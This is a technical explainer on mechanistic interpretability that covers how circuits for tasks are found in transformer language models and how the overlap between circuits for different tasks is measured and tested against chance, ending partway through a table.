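# Circuit overlap across tasks in language models: measuring shared nodes and edges, and what they show about shared mechanisms

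## What a circuit is, and what it would mean for two tasks to share a mechanism

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce those predictions. They often study one narrow task at a time, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and look for the small part of the model that accounts for the behaviour. That part is the model's circuit for the task.

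Once researchers have found circuits for two tasks, they can check how many parts the circuits share. Whether a large overlap means that the model solves both tasks in the same way depends on how researchers pick the parts and on what "in the same way" means.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that processes each position separately.

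The heads and blocks communicate through a running sum, the residual stream, which starts with the token vectors. Each head or MLP block reads the sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that because every contribution stays in the sum, a head in an early layer can directly affect a head many layers later.

This gives a graph whose nodes are the model's input, its attention heads and MLP blocks, and its output scores. An edge runs from each node to every node later in the computation, and a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all the nodes with an edge into it. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers study most, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, which makes 158 nodes including the input and output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024)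 reports 32,491 edges for this model. There are more edges than pairs of nodes because each head takes separate query, key and value inputs, so a connection from an earlier node to a head counts as three edges. The query and key determine where the head looks, and the value determines what it carries over.

Researchers can choose units other than heads and blocks. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention single neurons, or a separate node for every token position. The five models that Li and Subramani compared across tasks each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Two tasks may well share an MLP block but use different neurons inside it, so a statement that two circuits overlap means little unless the reader knows the unit.

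A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, often a very small one. In the Greater-Than task, the model must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this task, Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges.

### What counts as a task

In this literature, a task consists of clean inputs, matched corrupted inputs that call for a different answer, and a metric. In subject–verb agreement, for example, a clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a verb like "are", and its corrupted partner is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The metric is the total probability the model gives to verbs that agree with the clean subject, minus the total it gives to verbs that do not. Hanna and colleagues report that GPT-2 small averages 0.16 on the clean inputs and −0.16 on the corrupted ones. These values are small, no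 doubt partly because the next word after "cabinet" need not be a verb.

When a task has a single right answer, researchers tend to base the metric on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied task, the input names two people and then describes one of them handing something over, as in "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the bag to". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

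A circuit found by swapping values between runs on an original and a corrupted input is a circuit for the contrast between those inputs, so the choice of corrupted input matters. "Keys" and "key" differ almost only in number, so comparing the two runs isolates the parts of the model that depend on number. The model must also do work common to both sentences, such as registering that a verb could come next. Parts that do only this common work behave alike on both inputs, so swapping their values doesn't detect them.

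Examples in a single dataset may also rely on different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether examples under a single task definition rely on the same mechanism, and found that circuits from one variant of a task often fail on another.

### Scoring the edges

The most direct way to learn whether an edge matters is activation patching. One runs the model on the clean input, overwrites the value on that one edge with its value from the corrupted run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records how far the metric moves:

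$$\left| M(s \mid \mathrm{do}(e = e')) - M(s) \right|$$

Here $s$ is the clean input, $M$ is the metric, $e'$ is the edge's value on the corrupted input, and "do" marks an intervention. The formula gives the exact effect of corrupting one edge while leaving the others alone. But computing it takes a separate run of the model for every edge on every example, so scoring GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges on 2,000 sentences would take about 65 million runs.

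Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned an earlier shortcut by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda into a way of finding circuits. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(s)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted input, and $\nabla_v M(s)$ is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the input to $v$ changes. The score multiplies the size of the change by the slope, and so approximates the effect of patching as if the metric were a straight line near the clean input. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all edges at once.

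EAP's scores only roughly approximate the true patching effects. Syed and colleagues compared the two on a small model that completes Python documentation and found an $R^2$ of 0.27. On two of three tasks, EAP was nonetheless better than ACDC, the patching-based search of Conmy and colleagues, at recovering circuits that researchers had mapped by hand. Evidently a method can estimate individual effects badly and still rank many of the right edges near the top.

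A more damaging error is for EAP to miss an edge that affects the metric. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero and leaves it out of the circuit.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with this by taking the slope at several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one:

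$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

In this formula, $s$ and $s'$ are the token vectors of the two inputs, because the sentences themselves can't be blended. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching from the average slope along the path instead of the slope at one end. In the example above, the average slope is one third and the activation changes by 3, so the score has the correct size of 1. Five points along the path are enough in practice, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP but still needs far less compute than patching.

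The difference between EAP and EAP-IG is clearest on subject–verb agreement. On GPT-2 small, EAP underrated the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block, and Hanna and colleagues found its circuits useless until they included 1,000 edges. EAP-IG did not have this problem. On every task they tested, its scores correlated with true patching effects at above 0.8, higher than EAP's, but its typical error was not consistently smaller. EAP-IG is better at identifying the few edges that matter most than at measuring their effects.

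Researchers usually build a circuit from the $n$ edges whose scores have the largest absolute values. They ignore the sign because some components push against the right answer but still help explain the model's behavior. An edge near the cut-off may be included or excluded because of estimation error alone, which adds noise to every later count of shared edges.

### Checking that the circuit is enough

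A list of high-scoring edges is only a candidate circuit. It must also be faithful, meaning that the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit stops contributing.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, set out the procedure. One first runs the model on the corrupted input and saves every node's output. Then one runs it on the clean input, but gives each node $v$ a mixed diet:

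$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u \to v \text{ in } C} z_u \; + \sum_{u \to v \text{ not in } C} z'_u$$

Edges in the circuit ($C$) pass on what their source node computes during the current run, and all other edges pass on the saved corrupted values. Since a circuit usually contains at most a few per cent of the edges, most of the model is now processing "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gives "are" the higher probability, the circuit is producing the behaviour.

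Metrics differ in scale from task to task, so researchers normalise the result:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

Here $m_C$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, $m$ is the full model's score on clean inputs and $m_\varnothing$ is its score on corrupted inputs. For GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, $m$ is 0.16 and $m_\varnothing$ is −0.16, so a circuit that scores 0.112 has a faithfulness of 0.272 / 0.32, or 0.85. A value below 1 suggests that the circuit lacks some relevant edges, and a value above 1 suggests that it lacks edges that work against the right answer. As a circuit grows, faithfulness rises quickly at first and then slowly towards 1, so both of Hanna's papers use the smallest circuit found that reaches 85%. In the 2025 paper, which covers five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the agreement circuit needed 0.71% of the edges on average.

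Ablation means replacing a component's activation to see what depends on it. Researchers may replace it with a corrupted value, with zero, or with its mean over a dataset. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle object to zeros because real activations are seldom zero. Zeroing can push the model into a state it never otherwise enters, and performance may then collapse whether or not the component mattered to the task. They think means have the same problem to a lesser degree. Conmy and colleagues also prefer corrupted values, but they report that on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, their algorithm did poorly with corrupted values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

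The ablation method affects what two tasks appear to share. Swapping in values from a corrupted input removes only what differs between the original and corrupted inputs. Zeroing a component removes everything it does, including any general processing that every task needs, so a drop in performance after zeroing is weaker evidence that the component does something specific to the task.

A faithful circuit is sufficient for its task, but several different circuits may be sufficient for the same task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) acknowledge that a faithful circuit can still omit important components. Two circuits with few edges in common might therefore be different parts of the same mechanism.

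### Three things "shared mechanism" can mean

A circuit takes effort to find and explains only one narrow behaviour. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the worst case, in which a model would use a separate mechanism for each task and a full catalogue of circuits would be no simpler than the model itself. Circuit research can explain the whole model only if the same components recur across tasks and play the same role each time.

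The second half of that condition is easy to lose sight of, because "the two tasks share a mechanism" can stand for any of three claims:

1. **Same components.** The circuits of both tasks contain the same heads, MLP blocks or edges.
2. **Same job.** The shared components do the same thing in both tasks. A head that copies a name from the prompt in one task also copies a word from the prompt in the other.
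3. **Same algorithm.** The model goes through the same steps in the same order, with each step feeding the next in the same way.

Papers usually support the "same components" claim with a measure of overlap, most often intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of nodes or edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The other two claims need experiments on what the components do, such as intervening on particular heads or running one task's circuit on the other task.

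One of these claims can be true of two tasks when another is false. The same copying head could be the last step in a procedure that rules out wrong answers and in one that looks up the right answer, so it would do the same job in different algorithms. A model could also, in principle, run one algorithm in two separate sets of heads, and a count of shared components would miss the similarity. In practice, the most important distinction is between "same components" and "same job", because overlap counts measure shared components, while researchers often want to know whether those components do the same job. Merullo and colleagues' catalogue would get shorter only if tasks shared jobs or algorithms, because a head that appears in fifty circuits but does something different in each still needs fifty explanations.

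One reason to expect this gap is that a single component has room for more than one feature. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, typically as a direction in its activation space. In GPT-2 small, a single head writes a vector with 64 dimensions, and an MLP block has 3,072 neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this effect in small artificial networks and presented its presence in real ones as a suspicion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models.

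Li and Subramani argue that when the circuits for two tasks rely on different features in the same head or MLP block, the tasks "will inevitably share that component". Their argument requires only that a component can carry more than one feature, which is hard to doubt, and not superposition in the strict sense. Superposition would make the problem worse and extend it to single neurons.

The same attention head can carry different information in two tasks, as an experiment in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) shows. Each prompt states three numbered facts, each saying whether a connection between two made-up places is present or absent. One task asks about Fact 1 and the other about Fact 2. The researchers left the written question unchanged and shifted the model's early activations by a fixed vector, which they added when the question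 was about Fact 1 and subtracted when it was about Fact 2. On all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers, the model then answered the question that the prompt did not ask. They also measured how much the output of each of two attention heads changed when they altered one fact at a time. When the written question was about Fact 1, the shift raised Fact 2's share of the response in the two heads by 78.9 and 97.1 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B, and by 68.7 and 91.8 points in Qwen3-14B. If the circuits of both tasks included these heads, a count of shared nodes would record a perfect match on them despite the difference in the information they carry.

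The experiment did not test superposition, and restoring either head alone to its earlier output reversed less than 2% of the shift in the model's answer. One could also argue, with some force, that the heads do a single job throughout, which is to report whichever fact the task requires. Whether the job is the same depends on how broadly one describes it. The two tasks look alike if the job is "report the requested fact" but different if it is "report Fact 1". A researcher who claims that a shared head does the same job in two tasks therefore has to describe that job in enough detail that an experiment could show the head doing something else.

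## Computing the overlap of two circuits

Once researchers have listed the nodes or edges in two circuits, they can compute the overlap by counting. But the result depends heavily on how they built the lists. Choices such as the unit and cut-off can raise or lower the overlap of two tasks in the same model, so an IoU of 0.3 in one paper may reflect less sharing than an IoU of 0.1 in another.

### Choices made before counting

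Large units increase overlap, since two tasks can share an MLP block without sharing any neurons inside it. The unit also affects how much of the model a circuit includes. In their 2025 comparison of five models, Hanna and colleagues found edge circuits that contained on average 0.71% to 3.00% of the edges, depending on the task. When they scored whole components instead, the circuits included about a quarter of the model. Keeping a node means keeping every edge that leaves it, even if the task needs only one.

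"Neuron" has more than one meaning in this literature. Li and Subramani counted the neurons inside MLP blocks. For Hanna and colleagues, a neuron is one coordinate of a component's output vector. They score a component by multiplying the change in each coordinate by the slope of the metric and adding up the products, so each product is the score of one neuron. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, also used output coordinates when they compared ten string-editing tasks, such as copying or reversing a sequence, in a small transformer they trained. Sharing an output coordinate is different from sharing a unit inside an MLP block, so one can't directly compare neuron-level overlaps across these papers.

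Including MLP blocks raises node overlap, because circuits tend to contain all of them. In the five models of the 2025 study, every task's circuit contained every MLP block. Hanna and colleagues describe an "MLP backbone" that runs through all the layers, and nearly all the edges shared by every circuit connected one MLP block to another. Removing the backbone cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median edge IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

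Those two figures are hard to reconcile if the researchers removed only the edges that all the circuits shared. If the same edges made up half of every circuit, any two circuits would have an IoU of at least a third. Presumably the researchers removed the MLP blocks with all their edges, including the many that only one task used, so the shared and unshared parts shrank together. In any case, leaving out MLP blocks can change a node count a great deal and an edge count very little. Some older circuits, including the hand-mapped one for IOI, have no MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues therefore ignored MLP blocks in 2024 when they checked their method's circuits against the IOI circuit.

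Researchers must also decide where to cut off the ranked list of edges. They can take the top $n$ edges for both tasks (equal size), or the smallest circuit for each task that reaches a target such as 85% faithfulness on that task (equal faithfulness). Equal size keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can cut off part of a mechanism that needs many edges, and it gives a task with a compact mechanism extra edges that it barely uses. These extra edges lower the overlap if they are mostly estimation noise, and raise it if they are general-purpose edges that score a little on every task. Equal faithfulness avoids the extra edges, but the circuits come out at different sizes, which limits how high IoU can go.

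A stricter faithfulness target makes circuits larger, and larger circuits overlap more. In the string-editing study, Mondorf and colleagues train a mask that switches each neuron on or off, with one penalty for departing from the full model's output and another for every neuron left on. Weakening the second penalty enlarged the circuit for repeating a sequence from 1.7% of the neurons to 64.8%. Its faithfulness, which they score from 0 to 1 by comparing the circuit's output probabilities with the model's, rose from 0.106 to 0.994. The last increase, from 0.982 to 0.994, doubled the circuit's size. Two circuits that each contain 64.8% of the neurons must share at least 29.6% of them, so their IoU would be at least 0.296 even if the tasks were unrelated. Hanna and colleagues' 85% target is much less extreme, but they acknowledge that a different threshold could change their results.

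The next choice is whether to rank edges by absolute or signed score. Ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better, as Hanna and colleagues pointed out in 2024, but it could leave out several attention heads that lower performance on IOI. The choice affects overlap most when an edge helps on one task and hurts on another. Absolute ranking puts that edge in both circuits, so it counts as shared although its effects are opposite, while signed ranking puts it in only one. An edge that hurts both tasks also counts as shared only under absolute ranking. But absolute ranking also includes edges that hurt one task and do nothing on the other, which lower the overlap, so whether it raises or lowers overlap in total depends on the pair of tasks.

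A list of top-scoring edges may contain disconnected pieces. A node with no incoming edges in the circuit gets all its inputs from the corrupted run, so it behaves as if it were outside the circuit. A node with no outgoing edges can't affect the answer. Many researchers prune such nodes repeatedly until none remain. Pruning should usually raise overlap somewhat, because a stray edge in one circuit will seldom have a match in the other. It can also make circuits that started with the same number of edges differ in size. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, pruning reduced EAP's 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges and EAP-IG's to 916. It removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, leaving them with no overlap with any other circuit.

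In that work Hanna and colleagues reduced the problem with a greedy search, which starts at the model's output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a route to the output, though some may still lack inputs. They found the resulting circuits more faithful than those made from simple top-$n$ lists. The same three people went back to top-$n$ for their 2025 paper, so they used different methods to build the circuits in the two papers.

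Researchers can pool token positions or treat them separately. With pooling, an edge is shared if both tasks use it anywhere in the prompt. Without it, both tasks must use the edge at the same position. This usually lowers overlap, though an edge that both tasks use at many positions then counts many times. Treating positions separately also requires a way to match them across prompts. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how models check worked sums and labelled tokens by role, for example as the first digit of an equation's result. This was possible because all their prompts had the same ingredients. Greater-Than and IOI prompts can't be matched this way, since nothing in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" corresponds to the second mention of John, so pooling is the practical choice for unrelated tasks like these.

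Both circuits should also come from the same kind of ablation. Mondorf and colleagues ran their search twice, using means as the replacement values in one run and zeros in the other. The resulting circuits were similar in size but contained noticeably different neurons, especially for operations on a single string. If one task's circuit came from mean ablation and the other's from zero ablation, part of the difference between them would be due to the method.

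### The three measures and the size ceiling

Let $A$ and $B$ be two circuits, each a set of edges or a set of nodes, and let $|A|$ be the number of items in $A$. The most common measure is

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}$$

IoU is symmetric, so it can't show that one circuit lies inside another. Containment can:

$$\text{containment of } B \text{ in } A = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

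This is the share of $B$'s items that $A$ also has. Every pair of circuits has two containments, one for each direction. Some papers call the measure recall. Intersection over minimum (IoM) divides by the size of the smaller circuit:

$$\text{IoM}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

IoM is the containment of the smaller circuit in the larger, and therefore the higher of the two containments.

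An invented example in GPT-2 small shows how far the measures can diverge. Circuit A has 60 nodes and 300 edges, and circuit B has 50 nodes and 200 edges. They share 22 nodes and 45 edges.

| | Edges | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 300 | 60 |
| Circuit B | 200 | 50 |
| Shared | 45 | 22 |
| In at least one circuit | 455 | 88 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Containment of A in B | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Containment of B in A (also the IoM) | 0.225 | 0.44 |
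| Highest possible IoU | 0.67 | 0.83 |

A paper could truthfully report the overlap between these two circuits as 10% or 44%. The larger figure isn't necessarily more impressive, because random sets of these sizes would share about 19 nodes but only about two edges.

The last row follows from the definition of IoU. Two circuits can't share more items than the smaller one has, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one. If $B$ is the smaller circuit, then

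$$\text{IoU}(A,B) \le \frac{|B|}{|A|}$$

In the example, the edge IoU can be at most 200/300, or 0.67, even if every edge of B is also in A. Based on the average circuit sizes in the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, the edge IoU between the agreement circuit and the largest circuit, which is for a task about the colours of listed objects, would be at most 0.24. A low IoU between circuits of very different sizes may therefore mean either that they have little in common or that the small one lies mostly inside the large one.

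Even for circuits of equal size, IoU is lower than the share of items in common. Two equal circuits that share half their edges have an IoU of 0.33, because the shared edges count once in the union and the unshared edges of both circuits count too. More generally, if the smaller circuit is $r$ times the size of the larger and a fraction $c$ of it is shared, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{cr}{1 + r - cr}$$

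This lets us convert between the measures that different papers use. For equal-sized circuits, the 2025 study's median edge IoU of 0.11 would mean that two circuits share about a fifth of each circuit's edges.

Containment and IoM have no such ceiling for the smaller circuit, but a large circuit contains much of a small one simply because it contains much of the model. A "circuit" made up of the whole model would have an IoM of 1 with every other circuit. When Hanna and colleagues computed containment for all their pairs, the results seemed to depend mainly on circuit size. Large circuits covered others well and were covered poorly by them, whatever the tasks.

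The string-editing circuits show why it helps to have both IoU and IoM. Mondorf and colleagues report an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30 for most pairs of circuits. The circuits for reversing a sequence, swapping its first and last items, and moving its first item to the end form a cluster with IoU values of 0.36 to 0.42 and an IoM of about 0.60. Circuits of equal size with those IoU values would share 53% to 59% of their neurons, so size differences explain little of the gap between IoU and IoM in this cluster.

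Size matters more for the copying circuit, the smallest of the ten. It has about 13% of the neurons, while the largest circuit, for putting the second of two strings before the first, has 39%. Two circuits of those sizes can have an IoU of at most about 0.34. Mondorf and colleagues note that the copying circuit lies largely within the others, which they connect to the possibility that several of the other operations reuse copying. This is consistent with reuse, but a small circuit would also lie partly within large ones if the operations were unrelated.

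### Why nodes overlap more than edges

Node IoU is usually higher than edge IoU, and in the example it is two and a half times as high. This is because two circuits that share an edge also share the nodes at both ends, but they can share a node without sharing any of its edges. Head 9.6 might read from different sets of earlier heads in the two tasks, and it would still count as a shared node.

Node overlap also tends to be higher than edge overlap because a model has far fewer nodes than edges. GPT-2 small has about 200 times as many edges as nodes, so each node has about 400 edges on average. A few hundred edges are under 1% of the total, but they can easily connect a third of the nodes. Circuit A in the example has 0.9% of the model's edges and 38% of its nodes. Two circuits of roughly this size are almost certain to share some nodes, though they may share almost no edges.

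In 2024, Hanna and colleagues found that every pair of tasks they compared in GPT-2 small had a node IoU of at least about 0.25, while edge IoU was often between 0.05 and 0.15. The circuits for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems") and for naming the country of a capital had a node IoU of 0.58, but their edge overlap did not stand out as it did for closely related pairs such as the variants of Greater-Than. The two circuits used many of the same components with different connections, which is weaker evidence that the model uses one mechanism to look up the properties of words than high edge overlap would be.

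Some of the shared nodes may also be common to nearly any two circuits. Suppose circuits A and B both contain the input node, the output node and all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks. These are 14 of the 22 shared nodes. Without them, A has 46 nodes and B has 36, all attention heads. The circuits share 8 of these heads, so node IoU drops from 0.25 to 8/74, or 0.11. The overlap in heads is then about as low as the overlap in edges.

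Edge IoU can exceed node IoU. Suppose two circuits share ten nodes joined by 40 edges. Each circuit also has ten nodes of its own, and each of these connects to the shared nodes through one incoming and one outgoing edge. Node IoU is 10/30, or 0.33, and edge IoU is 40/80, or 0.50. A densely connected shared core with sparse additions in each circuit produces this result, so it is worth investigating.

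A "node IoU" can come from two procedures. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues found edge circuits and counted the nodes that those edges touched, which includes a node if even one of its edges ranks high enough. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues also scored nodes directly and built circuits from whole nodes, which includes a node if the effect of its whole output ranks high enough. The two procedures can give different lists of nodes for the same model and task.

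### An overlap measured position by position

The choice of measure matters a lot with real circuits, as a study of worked sums shows. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied why language models that can add two numbers often fail to notice a wrong sum. Their prompts contain a short word problem and a solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model must judge whether the solution is valid. In one task the error is in the equation, for example "5 + 8 = 16". In the other, the equation is right but the final answer is wrong. The clean input contains the error and the corrupted input doesn't, because the behaviour under study is detecting errors.

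They used four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and wrote eight differently worded templates. For each template and kind of error, they scored edges with EAP on 5,000 prompt pairs. They then added edges in order of absolute score until the circuit's faithfulness on another 1,000 pairs was between 99% and 101%, a much stricter target than 85%. The circuits had roughly 100 to 900 edges, counting an edge separately at each token position.

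To get one circuit per task, they merged the eight template circuits, keeping only edges that appeared in a minimum number of them. They chose this minimum separately for each task and model, aiming for a small circuit that was still faithful on all templates. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an edge had to appear in at least five of the eight circuits for equation errors, which left 245 edges, and in all eight for answer errors, which left 53.

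An edge counted as shared only if it was in both merged circuits at the same labelled position. The table gives the results and the highest possible IoU, calculated from the reported counts and IoM.

| Model | Shared edges | Edges in at least one circuit | IoU | Highest possible IoU | IoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49 | 249 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 66 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
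| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 141 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 235 | 340 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues report an IoU of 0.80 for Phi-3-Mini, but their counts of 235 shared edges and 340 in total give 0.69. Readers can catch this discrepancy only because the paper includes the counts, which is a good reason to publish them alongside any ratio.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has the least similar pair of circuits by IoU but the most similar by IoM, and both rankings are valid. Its answer-error circuit is almost a subset of its equation-error circuit, with 49 of 53 edges shared, so its IoM is high. The equation-error circuit also has many other edges, which keep the IoU down to 0.20, close to the maximum for circuits of those sizes. Llama's circuits are nearly equal in size, so the size difference barely limits its IoU, and it ranks second by IoU and last by IoM.

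The merging rule partly explains this difference in size, because an edge needed fewer votes to enter Qwen's equation-error circuit. But the circuits already differed in size before merging, with 142 to 721 edges per template for equation errors and 101 to 208 for answer errors. Merging also discards edges that matter only for a particular wording, which probably makes the two tasks look more alike than circuits from single templates would.

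Bertolazzi and colleagues also ran each model with only the shared edges intact to test how much performance those edges preserve. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 49 shared edges preserved about 79% of the model's performance on equation errors and 82% on answer errors. The figures for Llama and Phi-3 were between 72% and 74%. In Qwen2.5-Math, where the circuits shared only 20 edges, they preserved about 47%. The shared edges therefore account for most of the performance on both tasks in three of the four models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the IoU was only 0.20.

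This much sharing is less surprising given that one comparison can detect both kinds of error, since either makes the equation's result differ from the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads that attend strongly between the digits of these two numbers when the numbers match. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, the models mostly failed. Qwen2.5-Math judged 99% of prompt pairs correctly when only the equation was wrong, but only 3% when both numbers were wrong in the same way. A human reader who checks the sum would treat the two tasks differently, but these models mostly compare the two numbers in both. The high overlap is therefore closer to what we would see if we compared one task with itself than to evidence that the models reuse a circuit across distinct tasks.

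The researchers also found circuits for computing the sum, and concluded that models compute and check sums in separate parts of the network. They based this mainly on depth, since the edges for computing were mostly in higher layers and those for checking were mostly in the middle ones. A position-by-position IoU could not have tested this, because it would have been close to zero even if the model had used identical heads for both tasks. Most of the checking edges are at the final answer, but the prompts for the computing task stop at the equals sign and don't include that position.

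### Weighting edges by their scores

IoU, containment and IoM consider only whether an edge is in a circuit, so the most important edge counts the same as one that scored barely high enough to be included. This loses important information, because a few edges, such as the one from the token vectors to the first MLP block in GPT-2 small, can matter far more than the rest. Hanna and colleagues suggested in 2024 that taking edge scores into account might make overlap better reflect how circuits behave when run.

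The simplest candidate is a weighted containment, which Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2025. If $b_e$ is the score of edge $e$ on B's task, a natural way to write it is

$$\frac{\sum_{e \in A \cap B} |b_e|}{\sum_{e \in B} |b_e|}$$

In the invented example, A has 45 of B's 200 edges, so plain containment is 0.225. If those 45 edges accounted for 60% of B's total score, weighted containment would be 0.60. If their scores were all near the cut-off, it might be 0.05. Weighted containment would thus distinguish two cases that have the same plain containment.

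Other measures do away with the cut-off and compare the scores of every edge in the model. One can list all the scores for the first task as a vector $a$ and all those for the second as a vector $b$, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_e a_e b_e}{\sqrt{\sum_e a_e^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e b_e^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the scores are proportional and 0 if no edge with a score on one task has a score on the other. With signed scores, an edge that helps one task and hurts the other lowers it, whereas a count of shared edges would treat that edge as a match. A weighted graph edit distance instead adds up the differences:

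$$D(a,b) = \sum_e |a_e - b_e|$$

The two sets of scores first need a common scale, because a metric based on logits produces larger scores than one based on probabilities. For example, dividing each vector by the sum of its absolute values would make $D$ range from 0 for identical scores to 2 for scores on entirely different edges. Both measures avoid unequal circuit sizes, since neither requires a circuit.

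Cosine similarity and weighted graph edit distance have not worked so far for comparing tasks. In pilot experiments, Hanna and colleagues got very similar values for all pairs of circuits, so neither measure could distinguish closely related pairs from unrelated ones. They think this is probably because EAP and EAP-IG estimate effect sizes poorly.

Small errors in edge scores can swamp a distance that sums over all edges, as a rough calculation shows. On IOI, GPT-2 small's average logit difference falls from 3.80 on clean inputs to 0.03 on corrupted ones, a drop of 3.77. If each edge's score were off by just 0.001, the errors over 32,491 edges would add up to more than 32. The distance would then mostly measure error, and the error would be much the same for every pair of tasks. IoU is less affected because it uses only the order of the edges and a cut-off, which excludes most of the small,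 unreliable scores.

This objection applies to the estimated scores, not to weighting itself. In a small model, researchers can compute the true effects by patching every edge, as Hanna and colleagues did for six tasks in GPT-2 small. Weighted measures based on those effects might well separate the pairs. Hanna and colleagues also encouraged researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits, since weighted comparisons require them.

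Overlap can also be computed from rankings of edges. To compare scoring methods on a single task, Hanna and colleagues took the top $n$ edges from each method and divided the number in common by $n$, for every $n$ from 1 to 400. The same procedure would work for one method on two tasks. It doesn't require accurate effect sizes or a single cut-off, and it uses the same number of edges from each task at every step. If the overlap starts high and falls as $n$ grows, that would mean the tasks share their most important edges, while an overlap that starts low and rises would mean they share mostly minor ones.

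## Testing an overlap against chance

Two sets of nodes from the same model will usually overlap, whatever the tasks. In the invented example above, the two circuits share 22 nodes, but random sets of the same sizes would share about 19. An overlap is evidence of a shared mechanism only to the extent that it exceeds what unrelated circuits would share.

The hard part is deciding what unrelated circuits look like. Researchers usually draw nodes or edges uniformly at random. This gives an exact formula for the overlap expected by chance, but almost any pair of real circuits will overlap more than this.

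### The hypergeometric test

Suppose a model has $N$ items, which may be edges or nodes. Circuit A has $n$ of them and circuit B has $K$. Hold B fixed and draw A's $n$ items at random without replacement, so that each of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible sets is equally likely. A set that shares exactly $k$ items with B consists of $k$ of B's $K$ items and $n-k$ of the $N-K$ items outside B. The probability of sharing exactly $k$ is therefore

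$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of being dealt a certain number of aces. Hanna and colleagues give the formula for edges in an appendix to their 2025 paper and note that it also works for nodes. Swapping A and B doesn't change the result.

Each of A's items has a $K/N$ chance of also being in B, so the expected number of shared items is $nK/N$. The p-value is the probability of sharing at least as many items as the real circuits do:

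$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

In SciPy, the Python library that Hanna and colleagues used, the first term of this sum is easy to leave out. The survival function `hypergeom.sf(x, N, K, n)` returns the probability of sharing *more than* `x` items, so the right call is `hypergeom.sf(k - 1, N, K, n)`. For the 22 shared nodes, this gives 0.188. Passing `k` instead gives 0.108, which makes the overlap look more surprising than it is. Subtracting the cumulative function from 1 is mathematically correct, but floating-point arithmetic rounds very small p-values to zero.

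The test gives very different results for the edges and nodes of the example:

| | Edges | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
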